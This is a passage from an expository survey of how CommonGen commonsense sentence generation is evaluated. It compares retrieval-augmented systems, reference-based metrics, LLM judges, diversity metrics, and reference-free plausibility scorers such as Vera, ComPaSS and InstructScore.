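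| Method | Captions and training sentences | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sentence, unchanged | 27.9 | 15.0 |
| BART with the retrieved sentence | 32.7 | 31.8 |
| EKI-BART | 33.4 | 32.5 |

People wrote the sentences in both collections, and presumably nearly all of them make sense. Yet the unchanged captions score almost twice as high as the unchanged Wikipedia sentences. The captions even beat GPT-2 trained on the task, which scored 24.5 in the same comparison.

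Coverage probably explains only a little of this. Fan and colleagues counted how many concepts each retrieved sentence shared with its reference, apparently on the training data. The average works out at about 2.5 for captions and 2.4 for Wikipedia. The sentences differ more in what they describe and how they describe it. Content matters as well as style, because the task asks for everyday scenes and an encyclopedia contains few of them. But returning a caption unchanged requires no reasoning about the given words, so a SPICE score of 27.9 can't be evidence of such reasoning.

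The Wikipedia results are also evidence that retrieval does more than teach style. Wikipedia sentences don't resemble captions, yet they raised BART's score by 1.7 points, about two thirds of the 2.6 points gained with captions. Retrieval may have supplied information about how the concepts fit together, or it may only have helped BART include more of the given words.

The published examples do make more sense with retrieval. Given *front*, *guitar*, *microphone* and *sit*, BART wrote "guitar sits in front of a microphone in the front". With a retrieved sentence about a singer, it wrote "A singer sitting in front of the audiences while playing guitar." The second output is much more plausible, although it leaves out the microphone.

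Wang and colleagues chose RE-T5's retrieval collections to match the distribution of CommonGen. The retrieved sentences alone scored 29.6 on SPICE, only 1.2 points below their T5-base without retrieval, and the full system scored 34.3.

One of their examples shows both improved sense and borrowed style. Given *trailer*, *shirt*, *side*, *sit* and *road*, T5 wrote "A man sits on the side of a trailer and a shirt." RE-T5 instead described a man in a white shirt and black pants sitting on the side of a trailer on the road. The man now wears the shirt instead of sitting on it. The black pants aren't among the given words and come from a retrieved sentence.

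### Choosing sentences by BLEU

He, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Metric-guided Distillation*, went further with DKMR² by using a metric to decide which sentences to retrieve. The system works as follows:

1. A retriever searches about 3.8 million sentences, mostly from caption collections and sentence-pair datasets, for 100 candidates.
2. On the training data, BLEU scores a sample of candidates against the references, and a second network, the ranker, learns to put them in the same order without seeing the references.
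3. The retriever learns to imitate the ranker's scores.
4. BART receives the concept set and the two highest-ranked sentences, and writes the answer.

If *z*₁, *z*₂, … are the ranker's scores for the candidates, listed from the highest BLEU to the lowest, the ranker is trained to minimize

loss = −Σₖ log( e^*z*ₖ / Σᵢ≥ₖ e^*z*ᵢ )

The loss is small when each sentence gets a much higher score than all those with a lower BLEU.

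He and colleagues' system learns to favor retrieved sentences whose wording is close to the references, whether or not other candidates are equally sensible. However, BLEU doesn't directly control what BART writes, and the researchers don't train on the test references.

The method scored well on the metrics. On the original test references, training the ranker on BLEU raised the finished sentences' BLEU-4 from 60.3 to 64.2 and their SPICE from 42.3 to 43.4. For the retriever, BLEU-4 rose from 55.5 to 62.5 and SPICE from 39.9 to 42.4. Training the ranker on ROUGE-2 instead produced an even higher BLEU-4 of 65.2, so the gain doesn't depend on training with BLEU. SPICE also rose, although the ranker was never trained on it. But all these metrics use the same references, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the sentences made more sense or only resembled the references more closely.

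He and colleagues also give an example in which DKMR²'s output clearly makes more sense than BART's. Given the words *eye*, *hang*, *head*, *shut* and *squeeze*, BART alone produced "He squeezes her head shut, then grasps her eyes shut." DKMR² produced "A baby with a blue shirt hangs his head and squeezes his eyes shut." The baby and its blue shirt come from a retrieved sentence.

None of the papers on EKI-BART, RE-T5 and DKMR² reports human ratings, so the only evidence that these systems improved plausibility is their scores and a few chosen examples. The examples make it likely that retrieval prevents some absurd sentences, but they don't show how often.

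### The effect of one more reference

Early on, the leaderboard's organizers added a fifth reference to the original four or so for each concept set. The concept sets stayed the same, so comparing scores from before and after the change shows how much they depend on the references.

| System | SPICE, four references | SPICE, five | BLEU-4, four references | BLEU-4, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 31.60 | 28.86 | 28.60 | 31.96 |
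| BART | 30.60 | 28.00 | 26.30 | 31.83 |
| EKI-BART | 33.40 | 29.58 | 36.10 | 35.95 |
| KFCNet | 39.15 | 33.91 | 51.46 | 43.62 |
| DKMR² | 43.37 | 34.59 | 64.19 | 44.33 |

As expected, adding references lowered SPICE for every system, because no single sentence can match all the tuples they add. If Lin and colleagues scored each writer against the other four, people also had the advantage of fewer references, which raised T5-Large's score by 2.7 points.

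BLEU-4 should have risen, because an extra reference can only add matching n-grams. It did rise for T5-Large and BART, but it fell by 8 points for KFCNet and by 20 for DKMR², far too much for the brevity penalty to explain. Something else must have changed, such as the systems' outputs, the older references or the scoring procedure. He and colleagues don't discuss the drop. DKMR²'s SPICE lead over KFCNet also shrank, from 4.2 points to 0.7. Before the drop, its BLEU-4 was 64.19, well above the human score of 46.49, which would be strange if the human score were a limit on quality.

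### GPT-4 against the human sentences

USC INK Lab no longer maintains the old leaderboard and refers researchers to *CommonGen-Lite*, a newer evaluation from Ai2 that uses 400 of the test concept sets and 900 human references. GPT-4-turbo compares a system's sentence with a human one and chooses the one that describes a more natural and common scene, or declares a tie. This avoids penalizing a system for describing a different scene from the reference.

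By this test, the two versions of GPT-4 won or tied about half the time, and GPT-3.5 did almost as well (49.8%). The other models ranged from 15% to 39%. The percentages are consistent with 900 comparisons, which would give a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the scores of the three OpenAI models are too close to tell apart.

A score of 50% may not mean that GPT-4 matches people, because ties count in the system's favour. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would have won 40% and people 50%. The judge, GPT-4-turbo, may also favour sentences like its own, and one of the two GPT-4 versions tested was an early release of the same model.

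The instructions, by contrast, tell the judge to prefer the shorter sentence when both describe the same scene. Human references averaged 12.8 words, and GPT-4's sentences averaged 14.1 or 14.9. Across the 11 models on the leaderboard, the Pearson correlation between average length and win-or-tie rate is −0.59, although some of the wordier models may simply be weaker.

Ai2 publishes the judge's verdicts for several concept sets, which allows a small comparison with word overlap. For *car*, *drive*, *road* and *water*, the reference is "A man drives the car slowly because there is water on the road". The judge preferred four of the ten systems' sentences to it, including "The car drives smoothly on the wet road, splashing water as it goes." Each of the four contains two of the reference's 12 pairs of adjacent words, which gives a ROUGE-2 of 0.17. Of the six sentences that lost to the reference,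 two also score 0.17 and four score 0.25, including "The car drives on the road by the water."

In this example, no preferred sentence overlaps more with the reference than any rejected one. One concept set is weak evidence, and the judge's choices aren't always convincing. For *hat*, *knit*, *pile*, *rock* and *sit*, it chose the human-written "The woman sat on a pile of rocks and knitted a hat" over the sentences from all ten systems. One of the rejected GPT-4 sentences had the woman sitting on a rock with a pile of yarn beside her, arguably the more ordinary scene.

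### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* applied a similar test to all 1,497 test concept sets, with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4-turbo won or tied 58.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, did so 44.0% of the time. GPT-4-turbo's higher figure than in Ai2's test doesn't show that it had improved, because the judge, prompt and concept sets were all different. Its sentences were also shorter, averaging 12.9 words, and the judge's instructions may have favored shorter sentences.

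The same study had GPT-4-turbo write deliberate nonsense from the given words, such as a frisbee throwing a dog into the sky to catch stars. These sentences won or tied only 1.3% of the time. A ranking by coverage would still have put them above the sensible sentences, because 95.4% of them included every given word, compared with 86.5% of the sensible ones.

Sakai and colleagues tested 36 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 192 sets of four words. They presented each set in all 24 orders, and the models had to write a sentence that used the words in the order given. The best model, the largest Llama 3.1, did so about three quarters of the time. The researchers judged quality without references, using the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each sentence. This score mainly rewards predictable wording, so it is also an indirect measure of whether a sentence makes sense.

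When the prompt did not mention order, models often wrote the same sentence for several arrangements of the same words. Only about 72% of GPT-4o's sentences were distinct. The small model Gemma2-2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for every order of *dock*, *dog*, *jump* and *water*, even with a prompt that asked it to follow the order. Such sentences are plausible, and a reference-based metric will usually reward models for converging on the most conventional scene.

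Newer work still compares generated sentences with human ones. *GIFT* (2026), which trains language models by having them play games, used Ai2's procedure to test how well the training carried over to other tasks. GPT-4o compared the models' sentences with the human references, in random order so that position would not affect the result.

### What raters think of the references

The raters in the BOOST study gave the references the highest commonsense rating, 3.49 out of 4, against 3.46 for ChatGPT's sentences. Overall, though, they liked the sentences from six of the nine systems more than the references.

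Tian and colleagues attribute this to short, flat references, such as "The car drove through the snow." They suggest the same reason for the Alpaca model's lower overall liking score after brief training on CommonGen sentences (3.05) than when it was given only a few carefully chosen examples (3.20). Its commonsense rating was also slightly lower after the training (3.27 against 3.32). The differences are small, but there is no sign that training on CommonGen sentences made the output more sensible.

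Some references are also odd, despite the high average. For *table*, *dog*, *game*, *walk* and *fireplace*, one person wrote "The dog plays the game of walking from the table to the fireplace." Metrics use this sentence as a model answer. GeLaTo, a method that forces a language model to include the given words, produced "A dog is playing a game on a table next to a fireplace," which shares the SPICE relation (dog, play, game) with the reference. BOOST produced "The dog walked around the table while we played a game by the fireplace." This is the most sensible of the three, but it lacks that relation because people are playing the game.

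If only a few references are odd, they will hardly affect an average over the whole test set, but one odd reference among the four or five for a single concept set can change which output scores higher.

### Diversity

A program that writes several sentences for the same words should ideally describe several different scenes. Reference-based metrics discourage this if the references contain only some of the scenes. In the invented case with one scene at 70% and thirty others at 1% each, a program would get the highest expected score by always describing the 70% scene.

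Measuring diversity separately avoids this problem but creates another, because nonsense can also be diverse. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* tested 12 diversity metrics on sets of four sentences written from the same words. Some sets contained sensible sentences or paraphrases of them. Others contained deliberate nonsense, or sentences with their nouns or all their words shuffled. GPT-4o, instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, judged which of two sets was more diverse. On 70 pairs of sensible sets, it agreed with human annotators 80.6% of the time on average.

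Self-BLEU calculates how much the sentences in a set overlap with one another, and treats low overlap as high diversity. The Vendi Score estimates how many truly different sentences a set contains:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the sentences' similarity matrix, scaled to add up to 1. Four identical sentences score 1, and four with nothing in common score 4. Similarity can be measured by shared n-grams or by sentence embeddings. With embeddings, GPT-4-turbo's four sensible sentences scored 2.01 on average, about the same as two sentences with nothing in common.

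When judging which of two sets of sentences by GPT-4-turbo was more diverse, self-BLEU with 3-grams agreed with GPT-4o on 73.5% of the pairs of sensible sets but only 27.6% of the pairs of nonsensical or shuffled ones. The second figure is worse than chance, presumably because shuffling words destroys the n-grams that the sentences would otherwise share. An embedding-based version of the Vendi Score agreed with GPT-4o on about 80% of both kinds of pairs.

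Even the embedding metrics usually gave higher diversity scores to nonsensical or shuffled sets than to sensible ones. The study therefore recommends evaluating diversity only together with quality. If researchers measure quality by overlap with references, they will again penalize sensible scenes that the reference writers didn't think of.

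## Scoring plausibility directly

A reference-free score uses only the output, so it can't penalize a sensible sentence for describing a scene that is missing from the references. Researchers have based such scores on databases of everyday knowledge, the probabilities that language models assign to sentences, classifiers trained to recognize nonsense, and models prompted to judge plausibility. However, reference-free scores don't necessarily agree with human judgments better than reference-based scores do.

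### Checking a sentence against everyday knowledge

Tian and colleagues needed a reference-free score to train BOOST, because the training produced far more sentences than people could rate. Applied to the swapped sentence, "a dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it", their scorer would work roughly like this:

1. A language model extracts tuples that say what something can do, what it is used for, where it is, or what it is part of. It should find "dog is capable of throwing a frisbee" and "man is capable of catching a frisbee".
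2. The program gives the start of each tuple, such as "dog is capable of", to COMET, a model trained on databases of everyday knowledge. COMET generates 128 likely completions.
3. The program compares the tuple's actual ending with each completion, using sentence embeddings, and keeps the highest similarity.
4. It averages the results over all the tuples in the sentence.

If *t* is the ending of a tuple and *t*₁, …, *t*₁₂₈ are COMET's completions, then

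tuple score = maxⱼ cos(*t*, *t*ⱼ)

The reworded sentence should produce "dog is capable of catching a frisbee" and "boy is capable of throwing a frisbee". Both are sensible, so this method can rank the reworded sentence above the swapped one, no matter how its wording differs from the reference.

However, the margin may be small. COMET's completions for a dog could well include "catch a frisbee", and an embedding model may place that close to "throw a frisbee". Suppose the dog's tuple therefore scores 0.75 and the man's scores 0.95. The swapped sentence then averages 0.85, although the scorer should detect that a dog throwing a frisbee is implausible. The method uses no references, but its third step still relies on similarity of wording.

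Tian and colleagues compared the scores with the same human ratings they used to test METEOR and BERTScore. They tried three sets of tuples and scored each sentence by either its lowest or its average tuple score. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| Source of the tuples | Lowest tuple score | Average tuple score |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on GPT-3.5's extractions | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.281 | 0.299 |
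| Human-checked extraction | 0.346 | 0.365 |

The two automatic versions do no better than BERTScore with all references, which reached a correlation of 0.302. The version with human-checked tuples reached 0.365, but it would still agree with the raters on only about 62% of random pairs of sentences, compared with 60% for BERTScore under the same assumptions.

Some of the error comes from extraction. On 350 test sentences, T5 had an F-score of 73.2 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 had 78.9. T5 scored only 69.4 on what things can do, the relation that matters most in the frisbee sentences. The scoring was also lenient, because an extracted tuple counted as correct if more than half of its words matched the right one. For example, "Man is capable of throwing a frisbee" would count as correct for a sentence in which the dog throws it.

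Most of the shortfall must arise after extraction, since even human-checked tuples reach a correlation of only 0.365 with these ratings, while a perfect metric should reach about 0.93. COMET may fail to list a sensible action, or the embeddings may match a senseless action to something sensible. The four relations also leave a lot out. For example, one of BOOST's test sets includes *wear sunglasses* and *at night*. A person can wear sunglasses, but doing so at night is odd, and none of the four relations covers time.

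Averaging the tuple scores worked slightly better than taking the lowest one. Tian and colleagues conclude that sensible tuples make up for a senseless one. Another possible reason is that when only the lowest score counts, a single bad extraction can give a good sentence a low score.

The scorer was still good enough to train BOOST's models to write more sensible sentences. The training used about 1.5 million scored sentences for GPT-2 and 0.3 million for Alpaca, and even a weak signal can improve a model over that many sentences. The scorer would be much less useful for judging whether a single sentence makes sense.

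### Sentence probability

A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Adding the logarithms gives a score for the whole sentence, which researchers usually divide by its length:

score = (1/*n*) Σₜ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

Scoring plausibility directly is an older idea than neural networks. Porada traces it to measures of how often words occur together, including pointwise mutual information, log[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]. This compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, so a pair doesn't score highly just because both words are common. Such measures correlated moderately with plausibility ratings, at least for frequent word pairs. Newer language models are more accurate, but Porada notes that they still have difficulty with novel or counterfactual situations.

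Sentence probability distinguishes plausible from implausible sentences very well when the two are nearly identical. In *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), every model tested always gave the plausible sentence a higher probability than a minimally different implausible one. A context that makes the implausible sentence reasonable should raise its probability, but whether it did depended on the model and the kind of context. An unrealistic scenario raised it less often than an unusual protagonist did.

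The perfect result seems to conflict with the study by Michaelov and colleagues, which tested cases where word association and plausibility conflict and found that association often had the stronger effect on probability. The choice of sentence pairs probably explains the difference. If two sentences share nearly all their wording and its associations, any difference in their probabilities should come mainly from plausibility.

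Outputs for the same concept set are rarely minimal pairs. "The dog leaps to catch a frisbee" is as plausible as "The dog jumps to catch a frisbee", but a model will presumably give it a lower probability because *leaps* is the rarer word. A grammatical mistake also lowers the probability without making the event less plausible. Sentence probability should therefore be good at telling the swapped sentence from the reference, but less reliable at comparing it with the reworded one.

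### Vera

A classifier can learn to tell plausible statements from implausible ones using labelled examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained one called *Vera* on about 7 million statements, using T5's encoder (about 5 billion parameters). It gives each statement a plausibility score between 0 and 1.

Most of the statements came from two knowledge databases. Liu and colleagues made false versions of these by replacing the subject with a random one, which tends to produce obvious nonsense. The other 400,000 or so came from 19 question-answering datasets, where each answer to a question becomes a separate statement. These wrong answers are usually harder to spot. Part of the training compares the statements made from one question. If *z*ᵢ is Vera's raw score for statement *i*, it minimizes

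loss = −log( e^*z*_correct / Σᵢ e^*z*ᵢ )

This pushes the correct statement above very similar incorrect ones, which is also what the frisbee sentences require.

Vera's accuracy was 82% to 83% on benchmarks whose training data was not used to train it, compared with 78% to 79% for the best earlier model. Liu and colleagues also collected 27 commonsense errors that people had reported in ChatGPT's answers and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera detected the errors with 91% precision and 74% recall, which works out to 20 of the 27 errors flagged and two correct statements wrongly flagged. It gave a score of 0.04 to the claim that a marble sinks in mercury because it is less dense, and 0.96 to the corrected claim that it floats. But it gave 0.80 to the false claim "It is possible to draw a diagonal line in a triangle."

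These results are encouraging, but they come from a different task. Vera scores general claims that are either true or false, while "a dog throws a frisbee and his man catches it" describes a single event, which might have happened. Vera's scores are well calibrated, so about 80% of the statements with a score near 0.8 are true. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a statement is about as likely to be true as false, whereas a middling human rating of a CommonGen sentence usually means that the event is somewhat odd. Liu and colleagues add that Vera is not very robust to paraphrase or negation. Sensitivity to paraphrase would be a problem here, since two plausible sentences for the same concept set can be worded quite differently.

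### What counts as a good bad example

Which text a classifier judges implausible depends on the implausible examples in its training data. To test how much this matters, Ghazarian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Plot-guided Adversarial Example Construction for Evaluating Open-domain Story Generation*, trained the same classifiers on human-written stories and on implausible ones made in several ways. The crude methods replaced half the sentences with random ones, or replaced keywords with their opposites. In a story about a disappointed angler, for example, replacing keywords produced "unpacked it up and went home".

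Their own method corrupts a story's plot instead of its text. It reduces the story to a list of key phrases, then reorders or repeats some of them, or inserts contradictory or irrelevant ones. A language model writes a new story from the altered list, and this story is usually fluent but incoherent. A final filter keeps the examples that are hardest to distinguish from human writing.

The table gives Spearman correlations with human plausibility ratings, averaged over five raters per story.

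| Implausible stories used for training | Five-sentence stories | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences inserted | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Keywords replaced with opposites | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Several kinds of text edit combined | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Written from corrupted plots | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Written from corrupted plots, then filtered | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The classifiers trained on crude corruptions agree poorly with human judgments, presumably because real systems seldom make such mistakes. For example, a classifier trained to detect irrelevant sentences won't necessarily detect an implausible one, such as "a dog throws a frisbee."

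The higher correlations may come partly from recognizing GPT-2's writing, which people also rated as less plausible. GPT-2 wrote half of the 300 stories in each test and people wrote the rest, and the classifiers had learned to separate human stories from corrupted ones, most of them machine-written in the last two rows. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that long stories by current models were easy for both people and metrics to identify. The classifiers also transferred unevenly between story lengths. The best one for long stories had a correlation of only 0.26 on short stories, while the best one for short stories had 0.60 on long stories.

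### ComPaSS

In *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed ComPaSS, a method that needs no training on plausibility. It compares the embedding of a sentence with and without a particular detail, and a smaller change gives a higher plausibility score. Adding *black* to "There is a penguin" should change the meaning very little, because readers already picture penguins as partly black, whereas adding *green* should change it more.

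In the tests, each method ranked possible colours, shapes or materials for an object, or possible answers to an everyday question. The table shows Spearman correlations with the true rankings. Mistral is a language model with 7 billion parameters, and EVA-CLIP is a model trained on images with their captions. BOOST took its comparison with COMET's completions from the ACCENT method.

| Method | Colours | Shapes | Materials | Everyday questions |
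|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Vera | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, sentence probability | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, asked to rank | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, ComPaSS | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| EVA-CLIP, ComPaSS | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

ComPaSS does best on the visual attributes, especially with a model that has learned from images. Text is a poor guide to ordinary colours because writers seldom mention them. Even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked black too high among the colours of sheep, probably because "black sheep" is an idiom. On everyday questions, the closest of these tests to CommonGen, ComPaSS is only 0.01 ahead of sentence probability, and that test had only 55 questions. ComPaSS also depends heavily on the embeddings. The Mistral version in the table had extra training in telling similar sentences apart. With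 a RoBERTa model that lacked such training, ComPaSS did worse than sentence probability on shapes and materials.

The correct rankings for colours, shapes and materials reflect how common each attribute is, so these tests measure typicality more than plausibility. A purple T-shirt may be less common than a white one, but a sentence about it makes just as much sense.

Applying ComPaSS to CommonGen would also require deciding which detail to remove. The method could compare *dog* and *man* as fillers for "a ___ throws a frisbee", but two system outputs usually differ in more than one place. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives only comparisons and has no threshold for calling a sentence implausible.

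### InstructScore

A large language model can also point out what is wrong with a sentence. InstructScore, by Xu and colleagues, lists a sentence's errors, giving the location, type and severity of each and an explanation. It then subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, up to five errors. If it listed the dog throwing the frisbee as a major error and found no others, the swapped sentence would score −5, compared with 0 for a sentence without errors.

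To train InstructScore, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write sentences with errors of specified types and explain the errors. Given the words *enter*, *exit*, *shopper* and *store*, GPT-4 wrote "Shoppers fly in and stay forever in the store", and explained that shoppers cannot fly and eventually leave. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, was trained to write reports that identify and explain such errors. GPT-4 then checked new reports for faults, and LLaMA was trained further on the best ones. InstructScore needs a reference as well as the output, but it can accept an output that describes a different scene if nothing in that scene is wrong.

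On pairs of CommonGen outputs that people had ranked, InstructScore had a ranking accuracy of 58.2%, or 69.9% when it was built on the newer LLaMA 2. BLEURT, the best of the metrics tested earlier, reached 39.5%. InstructScore had an advantage because its training data included material made from CommonGen sentences.

The unexplained treatment of ties may account for more of the lead, because InstructScore gives whole-number scores and two sentences often get the same one. If the LLaMA 2 version got no credit for ties, its 69.9% would mean that people tied at most 30.1% of the pairs. A random metric would then be right at least 35% of the time, and CIDEr, METEOR and three other metrics would be worse than random. InstructScore more likely got credit for tying pairs that people also tied, which BERTScore can almost never do. The figures therefore don't show how often InstructScore picks the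 better of two unequal sentences.

On image captions, the newer base model lowered InstructScore's Kendall correlation with human judgments from 0.30 to 0.21.

The error reports are useful in their own right because a reader can check them. On translations, human checkers judged 89% of the details in the reports correct. Before the additional training, some reports criticized phrases that appeared only in the reference. Xu and colleagues did not publish a similar check for CommonGen.

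### Asking a model for a rating

The simplest method is to ask a general language model how plausible a sentence is. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues used two models trained to evaluate text, Prometheus-2 and JudgeLM, to rate sentences in English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian. Both models and the human raters ranked English first. The researchers wanted to confirm this broad result, but it involves only four averages.

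The judges disagreed on finer questions. Prometheus-2 ranked Dutch above Spanish, while JudgeLM and the human raters put Spanish second. When the model generating the text was also given a sentence of context, JudgeLM rated some Valencian output as highly as English. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues suggest that such ratings may depend on how each judge was trained.

The human check covered 20 items per language, all written by one model, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. At least two of the three raters gave the same score to 75% of the English items. But three people choosing at random on a five-point scale would produce a matching pair 52% of the time, and more often if they favoured some scores. The study does not report the correlation between the judges' scores and people's scores for individual sentences.

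Studies from 2026 provide such correlations for related tasks. SemEval-2026 Task 5, a research competition, asked systems to rate how plausible a meaning of an ambiguous word is in a short story. For instance, a story might leave open whether *bat* means the animal or the club. Five people rated each item from 1 to 5, and the test set had 942 stories (*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, 2026). *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, when instructed to assess each part of the story separately, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.731 with the average ratings and did better than the embedding methods and specially trained models in the same study.

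This is far above the 0.30 that BERTScore reached in BOOST, but the two figures come from different tasks. A story with a clear ending may make a word's meaning obvious, which would make high agreement easier. The competition's other measure counts a prediction as correct if it falls within one standard deviation of the average human rating. GPT-4o's predictions were correct by this measure for 79.4% of items, but the test is easier when raters disagree more.

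Plausibility scores can depend heavily on which model acts as the judge. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asked models about 64 general statements that ascribe a feature to a category. When the models estimated how common each feature was, their Pearson correlations with average human estimates ranged from 0.38 to 0.85. Averaging the estimates within each group of models gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, usually matching or beating the group's best model. Averaging several judges is therefore sensible when the best one is unknown, although it cannot remove errors they share.

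### Where model judges differ from people

Models can rate strange sentences lower than people do. In Olsen and Padó's study, Llama 3.1 8B's most common rating was 1 out of 7 and Phi 4 Mini's was 2, while people used the whole scale fairly evenly. Olsen and Padó suggest that their human raters, who alternated between judging sentences alone and in context, may have begun to imagine contexts of their own. The models' lower ratings could be an advantage for CommonGen, because its task is to describe ordinary scenes, but they would still reduce agreement with more generous raters.

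Arguments also sway models' judgments. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 200 pairs of a question and a possible answer from two commonsense benchmarks. They had GPT-4o argue for and against each answer, then asked people and 17 models to rate the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The benchmark's answer was a bedroom, and GPT-4o's argument against it was that many people share a bedroom.

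Such arguments describe circumstances that might apply, but give no evidence that they do. On the more general of the two benchmarks, people and the OpenAI models gave similar average ratings without any arguments, about 3.4 and 3.3. An argument against an answer lowered people's average rating by 0.76 points and the models' by 1.25. People's average rating fell for 33% of the answers, and the models' fell for 74%.

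An argument in favour of the benchmark's correct answer lowered people's plausibility ratings but raised the models'. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may take a defence of an obvious answer as a hint that it is doubtful.

This could affect judges that write an explanation before giving a score. If such a judge first writes that a dog might fling a frisbee with its mouth, it may then rate the swapped sentence too generously. Palta and colleagues did not test this directly. These studies also used models older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may agree with people better.

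None of the sentence-by-sentence comparisons in this group uses CommonGen outputs, so they don't show how well a judge would rank several sentences written from the same words. A simple test would be to have judges rate the sentences in BOOST's evaluation and compute the same correlation as for BERTScore.

### Sense and coverage

A reference-free plausibility score doesn't measure whether a system did the task, because a plausible sentence may leave out most of the given words, so coverage needs a separate score. Training on plausibility alone even makes a system more likely to drop awkward words, as happened with BOOST.

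The usual instructions for model judges on CommonGen combine plausibility with coverage of the given words. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* prompts GPT-4o to prefer sentences that use all the given words and describe natural, common scenes. A sentence can lose because it is less plausible or because it leaves out more of the words, and readers can't tell which from the verdict. Multiplying the win rate by coverage afterwards penalizes a missing word twice. Researchers could measure plausibility alone by showing the judge the sentences without the given words.

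If a single number is needed, combining the two scores for each sentence is better than multiplying the averages. Suppose two systems each write 100 sentences, and for each system, 50 sentences use every given word and 50 make sense.

| System | Use every word | Make sense | Product of the averages | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the same 50 sentences do both | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| B: no sentence does both | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

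Multiplying the averages gives the two systems the same score, although half of A's sentences are good answers and none of B's are. With graded ratings, the equivalent is to multiply each sentence's plausibility by its coverage and then average the products. The separate figures are still worth publishing, because omitting words and writing nonsense need different fixes.
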